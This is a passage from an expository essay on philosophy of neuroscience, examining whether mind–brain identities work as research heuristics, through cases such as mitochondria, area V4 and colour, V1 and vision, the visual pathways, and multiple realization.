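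The identity also had to change because an organism has many more heritable traits than chromosomes, so a factor cannot be a whole chromosome. If a factor is part of a chromosome, then some factors must share one, and those factors should tend to be inherited together. Geneticists used this joint inheritance to work out where factors lie relative to one another, a technique called linkage mapping. Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, traces the later narrowing to visible bands on the chromosome and then to particular sites in its DNA. More recent research has complicated the identity again by showing that what a stretch of DNA does depends on its interactions with other parts of the cell. Wimsatt expects this pattern, in which researchers begin with a simple model where each part does its job alone and add organisation as the model fails.

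### The research cycle

McCauley and Bechtel describe what tends to happen when a psychological account and a neural account of the same process conflict:

1. The conflict leads to experiments on which account is right, or on how each should change.
2. The experiments produce more precise hypotheses about the systems involved.
3. Researchers in both sciences begin to speculate about what else may be true.
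4. These speculations suggest new ways of organising familiar facts within each science, and new things to investigate.
5. Some of the results conflict with the other science, and the cycle starts again.

They based this cycle on research into vision, but Bechtel's lecture gives a short example from cell biology. Cells release energy from food and store it in a molecule called ATP. By the mid-1940s, biochemists had described the reactions in detail, and cell biologists had found that the critical enzymes were in the mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell. In 1948 Albert Claude proposed that the mitochondrion was the cell's power plant. His proposal is a part identity in the terms used here, because it identified the structure that microscopists could see with the part that carried out the reactions biochemists had described.

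The two descriptions did not match. The biochemists could make the reactions work in a test tube only if the mixture contained membranes, and they had trouble separating the enzymes. David Green therefore suggested in 1951 that the enzymes were held in a fixed arrangement rather than loose in a simple bag. A year later George Palade discovered that the mitochondrion has two membranes and that the inner one folds inwards many times. He proposed that the enzymes were on these folds. This narrowed the identity by assigning the reactions to the folds instead of the whole mitochondrion, and biochemists set out to find where each enzyme was.

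Their work produced another conflict when Efraim Racker isolated an enzyme that broke ATP down, although the process he was studying builds it up. Microscopists then found small heads on stalks sticking out from the folds, and researchers proposed that the enzyme was in these heads. Peter Mitchell's theory explained both the enzyme and the need for a membrane. The membrane separates two sides, and the reactions build up a difference between them in the concentration of protons, which are positively charged particles. That difference drives the enzyme in reverse, so that it makes ATP.

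Claude's identity gave biochemists a reason to care about folds in a membrane and microscopists a reason to care about an enzyme that seemed to run the wrong way, although nobody deduced Mitchell's theory from it. Some philosophers would say Claude's claim was about location rather than identity, and Wimsatt himself came to think that scientists' discussions often fit that description better.

### Colour and area V4

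McCauley and Bechtel's brain example is V4, a visual area in front of V1. In the early 1970s Semir Zeki recorded from single cells in monkeys and found that cells in V4 responded to the wavelength of light, while cells in another area, MT, responded to the direction of motion. If normal activity in V4 is the processing of information about wavelength, on which colour vision depends, then particular kinds of damage to V4 should produce particular abnormalities in the experience of colour.

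Wavelength and colour are different. A sheet of paper reflects more long-wavelength light under a lamp than in daylight, yet it looks white in both. The ability to see a stable colour under changing light is called *colour constancy*. It requires the brain to compare the light from a surface with the light from its surroundings. An animal could therefore distinguish wavelengths and still lack colour constancy.

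In 1985 Wild and colleagues reported that monkeys with damage to V4 could still discriminate wavelengths but had trouble with colour constancy. In later experiments, monkeys with such damage also had difficulty with some shapes. In 1995 Heywood, Gaffan and Cowey removed cortex further forward in the temporal lobe and left V4 in place. Their monkeys became very poor at telling colours apart. So V4 did not seem necessary for all wavelength processing, and an intact V4 was not enough for normal colour vision.

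In people, the evidence comes mostly from strokes. Damage to the underside of the brain, near where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, can leave someone seeing the world in shades of grey even though their eyes still work normally. Neurologists call this *cerebral achromatopsia*. It seems to fit the identity's prediction, but these strokes, like those around Broca's area, usually damage neighbouring tissue too, and many patients also have trouble recognising faces or lose part of their field of view. At least one patient could still find the border between two patches that differed only in colour, although he could not tell what the colours were, so his brain must still have been using information about wavelength.

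V4 is also harder to locate in a human brain. As Bechtel and McCauley explain, researchers find areas such as V4 in people by giving them tasks that would excite the corresponding cells in monkeys and looking for increased blood flow. In doing so, they assume that the human area has the same function as the monkey's. If it doesn't, a patient's stroke could be evidence about a different area.

These results gave researchers who connected V4 with colour reason to describe its function more specifically, as helping to keep colours constant rather than as processing wavelength. They also had to include other areas in their account of colour vision and allow V4 a role in seeing shapes. That role is a problem for the original wording, because if some of V4's normal activity is the processing of shape, then at most part of that activity could be the processing of wavelength.

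McCauley and Bechtel anticipated some of this. They warned that evidence connecting an area with a function does not make it the area's only function, or even its main one, and noted that researchers disagreed about whether colour was V4's main function. They also pointed out that experimenters can discover only the responses they think to test for. Someone who tests a cell only with coloured lights will not discover that it responds to shapes.

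The experiments that damaged V4 tested a stronger claim than the one Zeki's recordings supported. V4 cells could process wavelength even if a monkey without them can discriminate wavelengths, because cells elsewhere may do so too. The experiments count against the idea that only V4 processes wavelength, but they leave open whether some activity in V4 is a form of wavelength processing.

### What follows from an identity alone?

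McCauley and Bechtel say that identities are premises of research rather than conclusions. Wright and colleagues object that almost nothing follows from such a premise. The premise that a is b does not by itself imply that either has a property F. Someone who learns only that the morning star is the evening star cannot infer that either is a planet. A traditional identity theorist can validly conclude that a is b from the premises that a is the only state that has F and that b has F. But swapping the premises and conclusion of a valid argument doesn't generally leave it valid.

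This is logically correct, but it does not refute the theory, because McCauley and Bechtel describe scientists who transfer what they have learned about a process under one description. That knowledge provides a second premise, "a has F". Together with "a is b", it implies that b has F, by the indiscernibility of identicals. Wright and colleagues also complain that the theory never specifies what scientists are supposed to conclude from an identity. Scientists should conclude that each relevant property they know one side to have also belongs to the other.

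One extra premise is rarely enough for an experiment, though. To predict that a monkey with a damaged V4 will fail a test of wavelength discrimination, a researcher has to assume all of the following:

- Activity in V4 is the processing of wavelength.
- The test requires that processing.
- No other area can do the same work.
- The damage disabled V4.

If the monkey passes, at least one assumption is false. Wild and colleagues' result is easiest to explain by giving up the third, which leaves the identity intact. A defender could always save the identity this way, so she needs independent evidence for the assumption she keeps and against the one she gives up. For instance, recordings that showed wavelength processing in other areas would support her explanation.

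The prediction that damage to V4 would disturb colour vision also doesn't require an identity, because it would hold even if V4 merely sent other areas a signal they needed for seeing colour. An identity demands more, since the processing and the activity must share all their properties, including their timing and the information they use. Experiments that remove an area test only a small part of this requirement.

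Wright and colleagues make another point that is harder to answer. Traditional identity theorists also use identities as premises, when they argue that an identity between a mental state and a brain state explains why the two always occur together. The heuristic theory therefore differs from the older one in how scientists use the premise. They adopt it before they have much evidence, in order to find properties that nobody has yet observed.

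A related worry is that the reasoning is circular. In 1974 the philosophers Ager, Aronson and Weingard argued against Causey that a theory cannot support an identity if scientists need the identity to apply the theory. McCauley agreed that Causey needed to explain how scientists justify such claims. McCauley's own explanation avoids the circularity because scientists assume the identity but not the result of the experiment. For example, Palade's microscope could have shown a mitochondrion with no internal membranes.

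### Usefulness and truth

A valid inference with a successful outcome may not show that the identity is true. A rumour of gold might persuade hundreds of people to survey a valley, and they could produce an excellent map and discover a new species of beetle even if there were no gold. False identities can be useful in the same way. Researchers learned a great deal by identifying visual processing with processing in V1, although most of that processing happens elsewhere.

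Wright and colleagues connect this problem with scientific realism, roughly the view that a scientific theory's success is good evidence that it is at least approximately true. If scientists regularly succeed by starting from identities that are probably false, a research programme's success is a poor reason to believe the identity it started from. This is a serious problem for some of McCauley and Bechtel's wording, since they say that scientists accept an identity because it stands up to evidence, stimulates new research and helps to integrate existing knowledge. Stimulating research is a reason to work on a hypothesis but not to believe it, because false hypotheses can stimulate research too.

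Standing up to evidence is different. Bechtel argues that an identity gains support when it leads researchers to expect something they would otherwise have thought unlikely, and they then find it. This resembles finding gold where the rumour placed it. The biochemists' experiments suggested that the power plant needed an ordered set of enzymes and a membrane, and microscopists found a large folded membrane inside it. A hundred experiments that happened to begin with Claude's claim, but would have come out the same way if it had been false, would have supported it much less. (Whether a confirmed prediction can favour an identity over a matching correlation is a further question.)

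A successful prediction also supports the specific version of the claim that it came from. The evidence about membranes supports an identity with the inner folds better than one with the whole mitochondrion. Likewise, successful work on V1 supported the claim that V1 carries out some visual processing, but not the claim that it carries out all of it, which later research rejected. A false identity can therefore lead to a true one, but the later identity needs its own evidence.

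This requirement also limits how often researchers can rescue an identity by revising it. After the experiments on monkeys, a researcher could retreat to saying that V4 has something to do with colour, but almost any result would fit that claim. If she says instead that some activity in V4 is the process of keeping colours constant, experiments could show that she is wrong. Cells involved in that process should respond to a red surface in much the same way even when a change of lamp alters the wavelengths that reach the eye.

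## How did the identification of vision with one brain area change?

Bechtel and McCauley's most detailed example of a revised identity is the one between visual processing and processing in V1. Neurologists settled on this identity in the 1890s, after a dispute about which part of the brain people see with, and neuroscientists gave it up between the 1960s and the early 1980s. V1's older names are the striate cortex, after a striped pattern that Francesco Gennari noticed in frozen slices of human brain, and area 17, its number on Brodmann's map.

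### Two rival centres

The early evidence came mostly from *lesion studies*, which compare what people or animals can do with and without damage to part of the brain. A lesion study measures how well the rest of the brain works without that part. In 1855 Bartolomeo Panizza reported that strokes in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, had left patients blind. He also blinded animals by damaging the same region. He published in local Italian journals, and few people noticed. In 1870 Theodor Meynert traced the nerve fibres from the eyes to a relay in the middle of the brain, the lateral geniculate nucleus, and from there to the occipital lobe. Hermann Munk then found that animals saw poorly after he removed parts of that lobe.

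David Ferrier, whom many considered the leading neurologist of the time, placed vision in the angular gyrus, a fold in the parietal lobe. His monkeys seemed to go blind when he destroyed the gyrus on both sides, and they lost little sight when he removed large parts of the occipital lobe. A mild electric current in the gyrus also made them turn their eyes to the opposite side. (This last result was ambiguous, because a monkey might move its eyes towards something the current made it see, or the current might simply have moved its eyes.)

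If visual processing is activity in the angular gyrus, destroying the gyrus should end vision, and destroying some other region should not. Ferrier's experiments seemed to confirm both predictions. Bechtel's draft lecture *An Exemplar Neural Mechanism* explains that they misled Ferrier because his cuts into the gyrus went so deep that they severed the fibres running to the occipital lobe, and his occipital operations left some of the visual cortex in place. Nobody knew this at the time. Other researchers rejected his claim because most lesion studies contradicted it and the known fibres from the eyes led to the occipital lobe. In 1881 Ferrier conceded that the occipital lobe was involved, but maintained that only damage to both regions could cause complete and lasting blindness.

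By the 1890s most researchers had identified visual processing with processing in the striate cortex, and so were quick to dismiss evidence that pointed elsewhere. In 1888 Verrey described a patient who had lost only colour vision, and linked the loss to damage beside the striate cortex. Most of his colleagues preferred to think that mild damage to the one visual centre removed colour vision and severe damage removed all vision. In the same year Edward Schäfer described monkeys without temporal lobes that could see but no longer seemed to know what they were looking at. They felt, smelled and tasted the most familiar objects as if they were new, and did so again when they came across the same objects a few minutes later. Few researchers took an interest until Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy reported similar monkeys in the late 1930s. Identifying vision with the striate cortex guided research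 towards that area, but delayed research on other areas by about half a century.

### Maps from wounded soldiers

A person can go blind in one part of the visual field, the whole area visible without moving the eyes, and still see normally in the rest. If seeing is processing in the striate cortex, then that processing should also divide into parts that damage can remove separately. Salomon Henschen found evidence of this in 1893. Patients with damage in different places were blind in different parts of the field, and he mapped the correspondence, though in reverse.

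Strokes cause damage too large and irregular for drawing such a map accurately, so bullet wounds were more useful. Glickstein (1988), in *The Discovery of the Visual Cortex*, counts soldiers wounded in the Russo-Japanese War among those who contributed to finding the brain's visual centre. The Russian army had introduced a new type of bullet that could damage a small part of the brain without killing the soldier. Tatsuji Inouye studied 29 men with such wounds and worked out that the centre of the visual field corresponds to the rear of the occipital lobe and the edges of the field to parts further forward. Gordon Holmes and William Lister produced a more detailed map from casualties of the First World War.

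Talbot and Marshall confirmed the map in cats and monkeys in 1941. Bechtel and McCauley say that Talbot and Marshall recorded from single cells, but Hubel and Wiesel write in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* that the recordings were of slow electrical waves, which come from many cells at once.

The maps supported the identity and made it more exact. Neurologists had looked for a centre of vision, but a wound in one part of it left sight intact in most of the visual field, so the centre did not work as a single unit. Researchers could now connect seeing in one part of the field with processing in one patch of cortex, though they still didn't know what that processing was. Henschen called the region the "cortical retina". The comparison shows how little a map explains, because the retina also has a map of the visual field and nobody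 thinks that seeing happens entirely in the retina.

### What single cells respond to

In *single-cell recording*, a researcher pushes a fine electrode into the brain until it picks up the electrical impulses of one neuron, then varies what the animal sees to find out what changes how often the neuron fires. The neuron's *receptive field* is the part of the visual field where a stimulus can change that rate. The method measures a correlation between stimuli and firing, but it doesn't show what other cells do with the signal.

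David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel first showed cats spots of light or dark, because their mentor Stephen Kuffler had found that cells in the retina respond to them. The cells they recorded from in the visual cortex did not respond. *The life of the cortical column* reports that in 1958, after several hours with one cell, they were sliding a glass plate with a black dot into the instrument when the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint line cast by the edge of the glass.

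They later repeated the work on monkeys, whose vision is closer to that of people. For Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, they lightly anaesthetised the animals, stopped their eyes from moving with a muscle relaxant, and showed them slits of light, dark bars and edges. They varied the angle, position, length, width and sometimes colour of each stimulus. In sixteen macaques they recorded 272 cells, most of which belonged to one of three types:

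- 25 *simple* cells responded to a line at a particular angle in a particular position.
- 177 *complex* cells responded to a line at a particular angle anywhere in their receptive field.
- 53 *hypercomplex* cells also needed a line at a particular angle, but responded weakly or stopped if it was too long.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each type of cell gets its input from the type before it. Several cells that detect spots lying in a row could feed a simple cell, which would fire when all of them were active. Several simple cells with the same preferred angle could feed a complex cell, which would fire when any of them was active. The details were guesswork, but the proposal described how V1 might process visual information, not only where that processing happens.

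The account also left much of vision unexplained. People see whole objects in colour, but the cells in V1 responded to short stretches of contour, and only 12 of the 177 complex cells were clearly selective for colour. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that these cells represent "a very elementary stage in the handling of complex forms", and they left the question of how the brain later uses this information for the future.

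These results did not by themselves refute the identification of vision with V1. Hubel and Wiesel had compared seeing, which a whole animal does, with the responses of individual cells, but thousands of cells that each respond to a bit of contour might together register the outline of a hand. They also allowed that V1 might contain types of cell they had not found. To reject the identification, researchers had to find visual processing outside V1.

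### Vision outside V1

The psychologist Karl Lashley had argued that there were no visual areas outside V1, also called the striate cortex. When he removed cortex from animals, the severity of the effect depended on how much he removed and hardly at all on where. He made an exception for areas that receive signals from the senses, such as V1, and as late as 1950 he insisted that visual habits depend on V1 alone. Many researchers thought that the surrounding cortex worked as a whole to combine the senses, partly because nobody had found a map of the visual field in it.

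Alan Cowey found a second visual map in 1964, in the area next to V1, which became known as V2. Hubel and Wiesel found a third map a year later. Semir Zeki made small lesions in V1 and traced the dying fibres to their destinations, then did the same from V2 and V3. This led him to V4 and MT, where he later recorded responses to wavelength and movement. In 1983 Josef Zihl and his colleagues described a patient who had lost the ability to see movement after damage to the blood supply of her brain. When she watched someone pour coffee, the liquid looked frozen, like a glacier.

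The cells least like those in V1 were in the inferotemporal cortex, on the lower side of the temporal lobe. Many researchers had thought this region served learning and memory. *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972) reported on 263 neurons there. One of them did not respond to any pattern of light the researchers tried, but fired vigorously when someone waved a hand in front of the screen. They spent the next twelve hours testing it with shapes cut out of paper. No simple measurement of the shapes predicted the cell's response, but the more a shape looked to the researchers like the shadow of a monkey's hand, the more strongly the cell responded. A hand shape with the fingers pointing down, an angle at which a monkey seldom sees its own hand, had almost no effect.

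Only three of the cells responded best to handlike shapes, and Gross and colleagues admitted that their collection of stimuli was poor. A much more general difference from V1 was the size of the receptive fields. The typical field in the main part of the region covered about 400 square degrees, the area of a square twenty degrees wide (a little finger at arm's length is about one degree wide). With the same equipment, they found fields smaller than one square degree in V1. A cell with a large field can respond to a shape in many positions, which helps in recognising an object wherever it appears.

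Cells in the inferotemporal cortex responded in anaesthetised monkeys that had nothing to learn, and none of them responded to sound or touch. This is evidence against defending the identity with V1 by saying that the inferotemporal cortex remembers things and doesn't see them. Earlier studies had also found that monkeys without this cortex struggled to learn to tell things apart by sight, although they could still do so by touch, hearing, taste and smell. So the region processes visual information, but these monkeys could still see fine detail without it. Whether to call what the region does "vision" depends partly on how broad the functional description is. If "visual processing" means only the analysis of contours, V1 remains a much better candidate. Nineteenth-century neurologists meant more than that, since they were looking for the part of the brain on which sight depends.

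By the early 1990s David Van Essen and his collaborators had counted more than thirty visual areas in the macaque. McCauley and Bechtel give the number as at least thirty-three, while Bechtel gives it as thirty-two in his lecture and says the areas take up over half of the cortex. Bechtel and McCauley thought that few researchers would object to identifying visual processing with processing in all these areas together. This is very different from the claim about V1. A long list of areas also gives little idea of what each one does.

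### Two pathways

In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed organising the list into two pathways that divide after V1. In their account, the *ventral* pathway runs down into the temporal lobe and processes what an object is, while the *dorsal* pathway runs up into the parietal lobe and processes where it is. Other researchers had already made a similar distinction between older parts of the brain and the cortex. The British Psychological Society's *One brain* credits Ungerleider and Mishkin with placing both sides of the distinction within the cortex, and says that "what versus where" soon became a favourite phrase among psychology students.

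The evidence included two experimental designs that Baker and Kravitz, in *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways*, single out as critical. One compared two tasks in which a monkey faced two covered wells, one of which held food. In the landmark task, the food was in the well nearer to a certain object, so the monkey had to judge position. In the object task, a different object marked each well and the food was always with the same one, so the monkey had to tell the objects apart. Damage to the parietal cortex impaired performance on the landmark task, and damage to the temporal cortex impaired performance on the object task. Each kind of damage also spared the abilities that the other impaired (Ungerleider and Haxby, 1994). This matters because a single deficit might only mean that one task was harder. If the object task were harder, parietal damage should have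 affected it at least as much as the landmark task.

The other design tested whether the temporal and parietal areas get their visual information from V1. Each half of the brain has its own V1 and its own inferotemporal cortex, so removing either area on one side leaves a working copy on the other. For the ventral pathway the experiment went as follows:

1. Researchers removed V1 on one side, say the left, and the inferotemporal cortex on the right.
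2. The monkey still had V1 on the right and the inferotemporal cortex on the left. Signals could get from one to the other only by crossing between the two halves.
3. The researchers then cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the halves.
4. The monkey now had one intact copy of each area but no route through the cortex between them, and it did badly at telling objects apart.

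An ordinary lesion study can show only that vision depends on an area. Step 3 of this experiment removed a connection but left both remaining areas in place, so it showed that vision also depends on the route between them. This is evidence about how the mechanism is organised as well as what its parts are.

### How the pathways changed psychology

McCauley and Bechtel give an example of how the two pathways changed a theory in psychology. James Gibson held that people see the layout of their surroundings directly, without inferring it, while other psychologists thought that perception depends on inference and on what people already know. In 1989, Ulric Neisser suggested that both sides of this long disagreement were right about different things. He identified Gibson's direct perception with the activity of the dorsal pathway, and he identified the recognition of particular objects, which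 relies more on inference, with the activity of the ventral pathway.

Neisser combined what neuroscientists told him with evidence from child development, and he thought that the system for direct perception had evolved later than the one for recognition. Margaret Livingstone and Hubel argued for the opposite order. McCauley and Bechtel expect conflicts like this to lead to new research, although they don't say that anyone resolved this one.

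David Milner and Melvyn Goodale made a larger change. Their evidence came from a patient, D.F., whose brain damage had mostly spared V1 but destroyed much of the cortex beside it. She could not recognise shapes or say whether a slot was upright or tilted. But when Goodale and his colleagues asked her to post a card through the slot, she turned her hand to the correct angle. Later scans showed no sign that her ventral pathway responded selectively to objects, while her parietal cortex was active when she grasped them.

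If the dorsal pathway processed only where things are, it could not have given D.F. the angle of the slot, which is a feature of an object rather than a location. Milner and Goodale therefore proposed that the dorsal pathway guides action and the ventral pathway perceives and recognises objects. Psychologists often shorten this to "how" and "what", and Creem and Proffitt (2001), in *Defining the cortical visual systems*, compare this scheme with the earlier one. According to *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape in perception*, the new scheme distinguishes the pathways less by the information each receives than by how each transforms it. Both can therefore use information about shape, the ventral pathway to recognise a cup and the dorsal pathway to fit the hand to its handle.

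D.F. was one person, and her damage was not confined to a single area, so her case is better evidence that one of the two abilities can be lost while the other remains than of exactly where in the brain each belongs. But it gave psychologists a reason to stop treating vision as a single process that only produces an inner picture of the world. Goodale and Humphrey, in *The objects of action and perception*, point out that most research on how people perceive objects had concentrated on that picture and neglected the control of movement.

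### Are the pathways separate?

Diagrams of the two pathways usually show two arrows leaving V1. Anatomists have tested this picture by injecting dyes that travel back along nerve fibres to the cells those fibres come from. Baizer, Ungerleider and Desimone (1991), in *Organization of visual inputs to the inferior temporal and posterior parietal cortex*, injected dyes of different colours into the parietal and temporal cortex of five monkeys, so that a cell supplying both areas would contain both colours. Such studies found largely separate routes out of V1, but also regions further along that supply both pathways.

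In a 2024 review, Baker and Kravitz conclude that neither pathway is a chain of stages. V1 sends fibres directly to V3, V4, MT and another area, V6, as well as to V2, and most connections run in both directions. After extensive damage to V4 and the area after it, many cells at the front of the inferotemporal cortex still fire at nearly normal rates and respond to much the same things. If the ventral pathway were a chain, these cells should fall silent. The pathways also lack a single endpoint where the brain completes its picture of an object. The ventral pathway alone has six major sets of outputs, some of them to regions involved in memory and emotion.

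Baker and Kravitz still describe two pathways, but as networks that exchange information. This matters for any claim that a pathway is identical to a function. If areas in both networks contribute to recognising a cup, then recognising a cup is not the same process as activity in the ventral pathway, even if the ventral pathway contributes most.

There may also be more than two visual pathways. Neisser had already suggested a third stream for perceiving and responding to other people. In 2021 David Pitcher and Ungerleider proposed a third pathway on anatomical and experimental grounds. It runs from V1 through MT into the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe, and they think it specialises in social perception, such as following the movements of faces and bodies. If they are right, both the original division into "what" and "where" and the later one into "what" and "how"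 left out a kind of visual processing.

V1 responds to more than input from the eyes. Gross and colleagues mention that cells in the V1 of anaesthetised cats often need a new sound or touch before they respond fully to what the eyes see. In 2010 Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker found that many cells in the V1 of mice respond much more strongly to the same pattern when the mouse is running. These findings don't show that V1 does anything other than process visual information, since a sound that wakes an animal may strengthen its visual processing without changing what information is processed. Evidence that cells in V1 carry information about running itself, whatever the animal is looking at, would be more of a problem for identifying V1 with vision, as V4's responses to shape were for identifying V4 with colour.

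*Wider Than the Sky* (2025) raises a more general doubt by arguing for an alternative to the idea that the brain maps the outside world. It calls the clarity of the standard picture, which owes much to Hubel and Wiesel, "deceitful". The wounded soldiers' blind patches are hard to explain unless places in V1 correspond in some way to places in the visual field. But that correspondence doesn't imply that the rest of the brain uses V1 as a map.

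### Refined or refuted?

McCauley and Bechtel write that research "entirely defeated" the identification of the visual centre with V1 alone. They also describe the history as one in which identities evolve and become more precise. The first description suggests that researchers went through several false identity claims, while the second suggests that they improved one.

| Identity proposed | What did not fit | What researchers kept |
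|---|---|---|
| Visual processing is activity in the angular gyrus | The fibres from the eyes lead to the occipital lobe | Parietal cortex has a part in seeing where things are |
| Visual processing is processing in V1 | Cells elsewhere process shape and movement | V1 analyses contours |
| Locating objects is processing in the dorsal pathway | D.F. could use the angle of a slot to guide her hand | The pathway, with a new functional description |
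| Recognising objects is processing in a separate ventral chain | Connections skip stages and link the pathways | A ventral network that does much of the work |

Taken literally, every claim in the left-hand column is probably false. An identity can't be partly true. If some visual processing happens outside V1, then visual processing is not identical to processing in V1, and adding V2 produces a new claim about a larger part of the brain. The claims also name different functions. "Seeing", "analysing contours" and "guiding the hand" describe different processes, so a researcher who moves from one to another replaces the original claim instead of making it more accurate.

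Calling a change a refinement means very little if the old claim only has to become true when "some" is added to it. The identification of vision with processing in V1 passes this test, since some visual processing is processing in V1. Ferrier's claim about the angular gyrus also passes, even though his side lost the nineteenth-century dispute. In 1884 he and Gerald Yeo described a monkey with a damaged angular gyrus that could evidently see its food but kept missing it when reaching for it. Later researchers found similar problems after damage to the parietal cortex and included that region in the dorsal pathway.

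The later discoveries came about differently in the two cases. Zeki found V4 by following fibres outwards from V1 and its neighbours, and Hubel and Wiesel's account of V1 made clear what other areas would have to do. The claim about V1 therefore led researchers to much of the evidence that made them replace it. Ferrier's claim did not guide the work on the parietal cortex in the 1960s in this way. Even for V1, the connection is weaker than McCauley and Bechtel's account suggests. Research on the temporal lobe began with Schäfer's monkeys, which believers in a single visual centre had ignored, and one of its best-known results came from an accident involving a hand.

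The history is therefore better described as a series of refuted identities, some of which helped researchers find the ones that replaced them. It looks like a single identity because the researchers were all trying to answer the same question. "The part of the brain that processes what people see" is a description, like "the inventor of bifocals", and they proposed one candidate after another for it. Neither the angular gyrus nor V1 fit. The description also presupposes that a single area does the processing, but in the macaque more than thirty areas share it.

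## What if one area has several functions, or one function several structures?

The identification of vision with V1 failed because many areas share the work of seeing. A single area can also have several jobs, as V4 seems to, and that is a problem for identity claims too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains what type identity requires with an example about mass. If having a mass of one kilogram is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds (in round figures), nothing can have one without the other. The same holds for a kind of function, M, and a kind of structural state, P:

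M = P → □∀x(Mx ↔ Px)

If a function M and a structure P are the same kind, then necessarily every instance of M is an instance of P, and vice versa. This is the indiscernibility of identicals applied to kinds. The function and the structure must therefore match one to one, and a single mismatch refutes the identity.

The match fails if the function occurs without the structure. If Ann recognises faces by one kind of neural activity and Ben by another, recognising faces can't be identical to either kind. Philosophers call this *multiple realization*. The match also fails if the structural state occurs without the function, for instance if the activity that goes with recognising a face also occurs when Ann recognises a car, though this would not refute a part identity.

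### Hunger in humans and octopuses

The best-known argument from multiple realization is the one that made many philosophers give up the identity theory in the late 1960s. Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, directed it at "brain-state theorists", who identified psychological states with physical and chemical states of the brain. It runs as follows:

1. According to the brain-state theory, every psychological state is a physical-chemical state of the brain.
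2. A mammal and an octopus can both be hungry.
3. The physical-chemical state that goes with hunger in a mammal differs from the one that goes with hunger in an octopus.
4. If being hungry were a particular physical-chemical state, every hungry animal would be in that state.
5. So being hungry is not a physical-chemical state, and the brain-state theory is false.

The first premise makes the theory very easy to refute, because one counterexample is enough to refute a theory about every psychological state. The fourth premise requires a one-to-one match. The argument is valid, so a defender of the theory has to reject a premise or make the theory less ambitious.

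Putnam had no measurements to support the third premise, but he thought it "overwhelmingly probable" because people judge whether an animal is hungry by its behaviour. Similar behaviour is some reason to expect that two animals are organised alike, meaning that their internal states affect one another and their behaviour in similar ways. It is a much weaker reason to expect the same chemistry. Putnam concluded that psychological states are probably states of this organisation, a view called *functionalism*. But he admitted that evolution might have produced the same physical state twice. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cell, and he described the resulting structures as virtually identical.

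A brain-state theorist could define a new state, "the mammal's state or the octopus's state", and identify hunger with that. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. Anyone could save an identity this way by adding another "or" whenever an animal didn't fit, so the identity would exclude nothing.

The second premise is open to doubt. Gozzano and Hill point out that Putnam must have relied on behaviour when he attributed pain and hunger to octopuses, since his argument depends on their brains being very different from ours. But behaviour can mislead us about mental states. People readily see aggression and flight in a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and some patients with brain damage can tell which way an object tilts although they report no visual experience of it. An octopus that searches for food might therefore be in a state that resembles human hunger only in its effects.

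### Coarse minds and fine brains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argue that Putnam's example depends on comparing minds more coarsely than brains. Humans and octopuses count as sharing a mental state because both look for food, even though they differ in what food they look for, how they look for it and under what conditions. Their brains, meanwhile, count as being in different states because of small physical details. Anyone who compares minds and brains this way will find multiple realization almost everywhere.

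Bechtel and Mundale think that psychological states and brain activity match again if both are compared at the same grain. A coarse comparison would treat the two kinds of hunger as the same and the corresponding brain activity as the same, while a fine comparison would distinguish the two in each case. The appropriate grain depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Bechtel and Mundale defend the coarse grouping of brain activity by describing what neuroscientists do. Brodmann compared fifty-five species from eleven orders of mammals when he mapped the cortex, and gave areas the same number if he thought they corresponded. Ferrier applied electric current to the brains of monkeys, dogs, jackals, cats, rabbits, guinea pigs and rats, and projected his results onto a drawing of a human brain. Modern researchers still work out the human visual system largely from studies of macaques. They also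 average brain scans from many people. Bechtel and Mundale argue that if people used very different areas for the same task, averaging should cancel out most of the activity, but it does not.

### Does matching the grain save the identity?

Brodmann's comparisons can't settle a question about octopuses, because all his species were mammals, which inherited their cortex from a common ancestor. Biologists call such shared features *homologous*. *Testing Multiple Readability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that homologous features are the wrong evidence and that the relevant cases are *homoplasious* features, which resemble each other although they evolved separately. If two species inherited both a brain area and its function, it's no surprise to find the two together again. An octopus would be a much better test. Bechtel and McCauley suggest that researchers may end up classing even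 the mechanisms of octopus and human hunger together, since evolution tends to reuse old mechanisms, but this is a prediction.

The most promising evidence that a function can have the same structure in different species comes from molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes John Bickle's argument about memory consolidation. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different brains, yet researchers found that the same chain of signals inside their neurons helps to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. When they altered one protein in the chain, the animals could learn something but not retain it for long. Kenneth Aizawa replied that the proteins and the DNA sequences that code for them differ between species.

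Even if the chain were exactly the same in every animal, it might not be identical to consolidation. According to Bickle, the chain has survived partly because proteins evolve slowly when many tissues depend on them. But if the same signals also occur in tissues that store no memories, the structure occurs without the function. Defining a structure broadly enough to include every animal that has the function can therefore also include tissues that lack it.

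Brain mapping raises another difficulty because, as Bechtel and Mundale emphasise, neuroscientists use function to decide where one area ends and the next begins. When they identify a human area by its function, as they do with V4, their method guarantees that the area and the function match. If they identify the area by its cell layers or connections and only then test its function, the two might not match, so finding that they do is evidence that the match is real. According to Bechtel and Mundale, layers and cell types distinguish only a minority of the areas in the macaque's visual system, while patterns of connection help to distinguish nearly all of them. Aizawa disputes their account of how much psychological function contributes to the maps. If he is right, the maps are better evidence of a real match than Bechtel and Mundale's description suggests.

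It is also unclear what "the same grain" means. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a blog post about the argument, lists ever narrower psychological kinds (vision, colour vision, and colour vision with three types of receptor) and raises the question of what the corresponding biological series would be. Cells are smaller than brain areas, but classifying smaller things isn't necessarily classifying more finely. Without an independent measure of grain, a defender of the identity could call two grains "the same" exactly when they produce a one-to-one match, and then no discovery could count against the identity.

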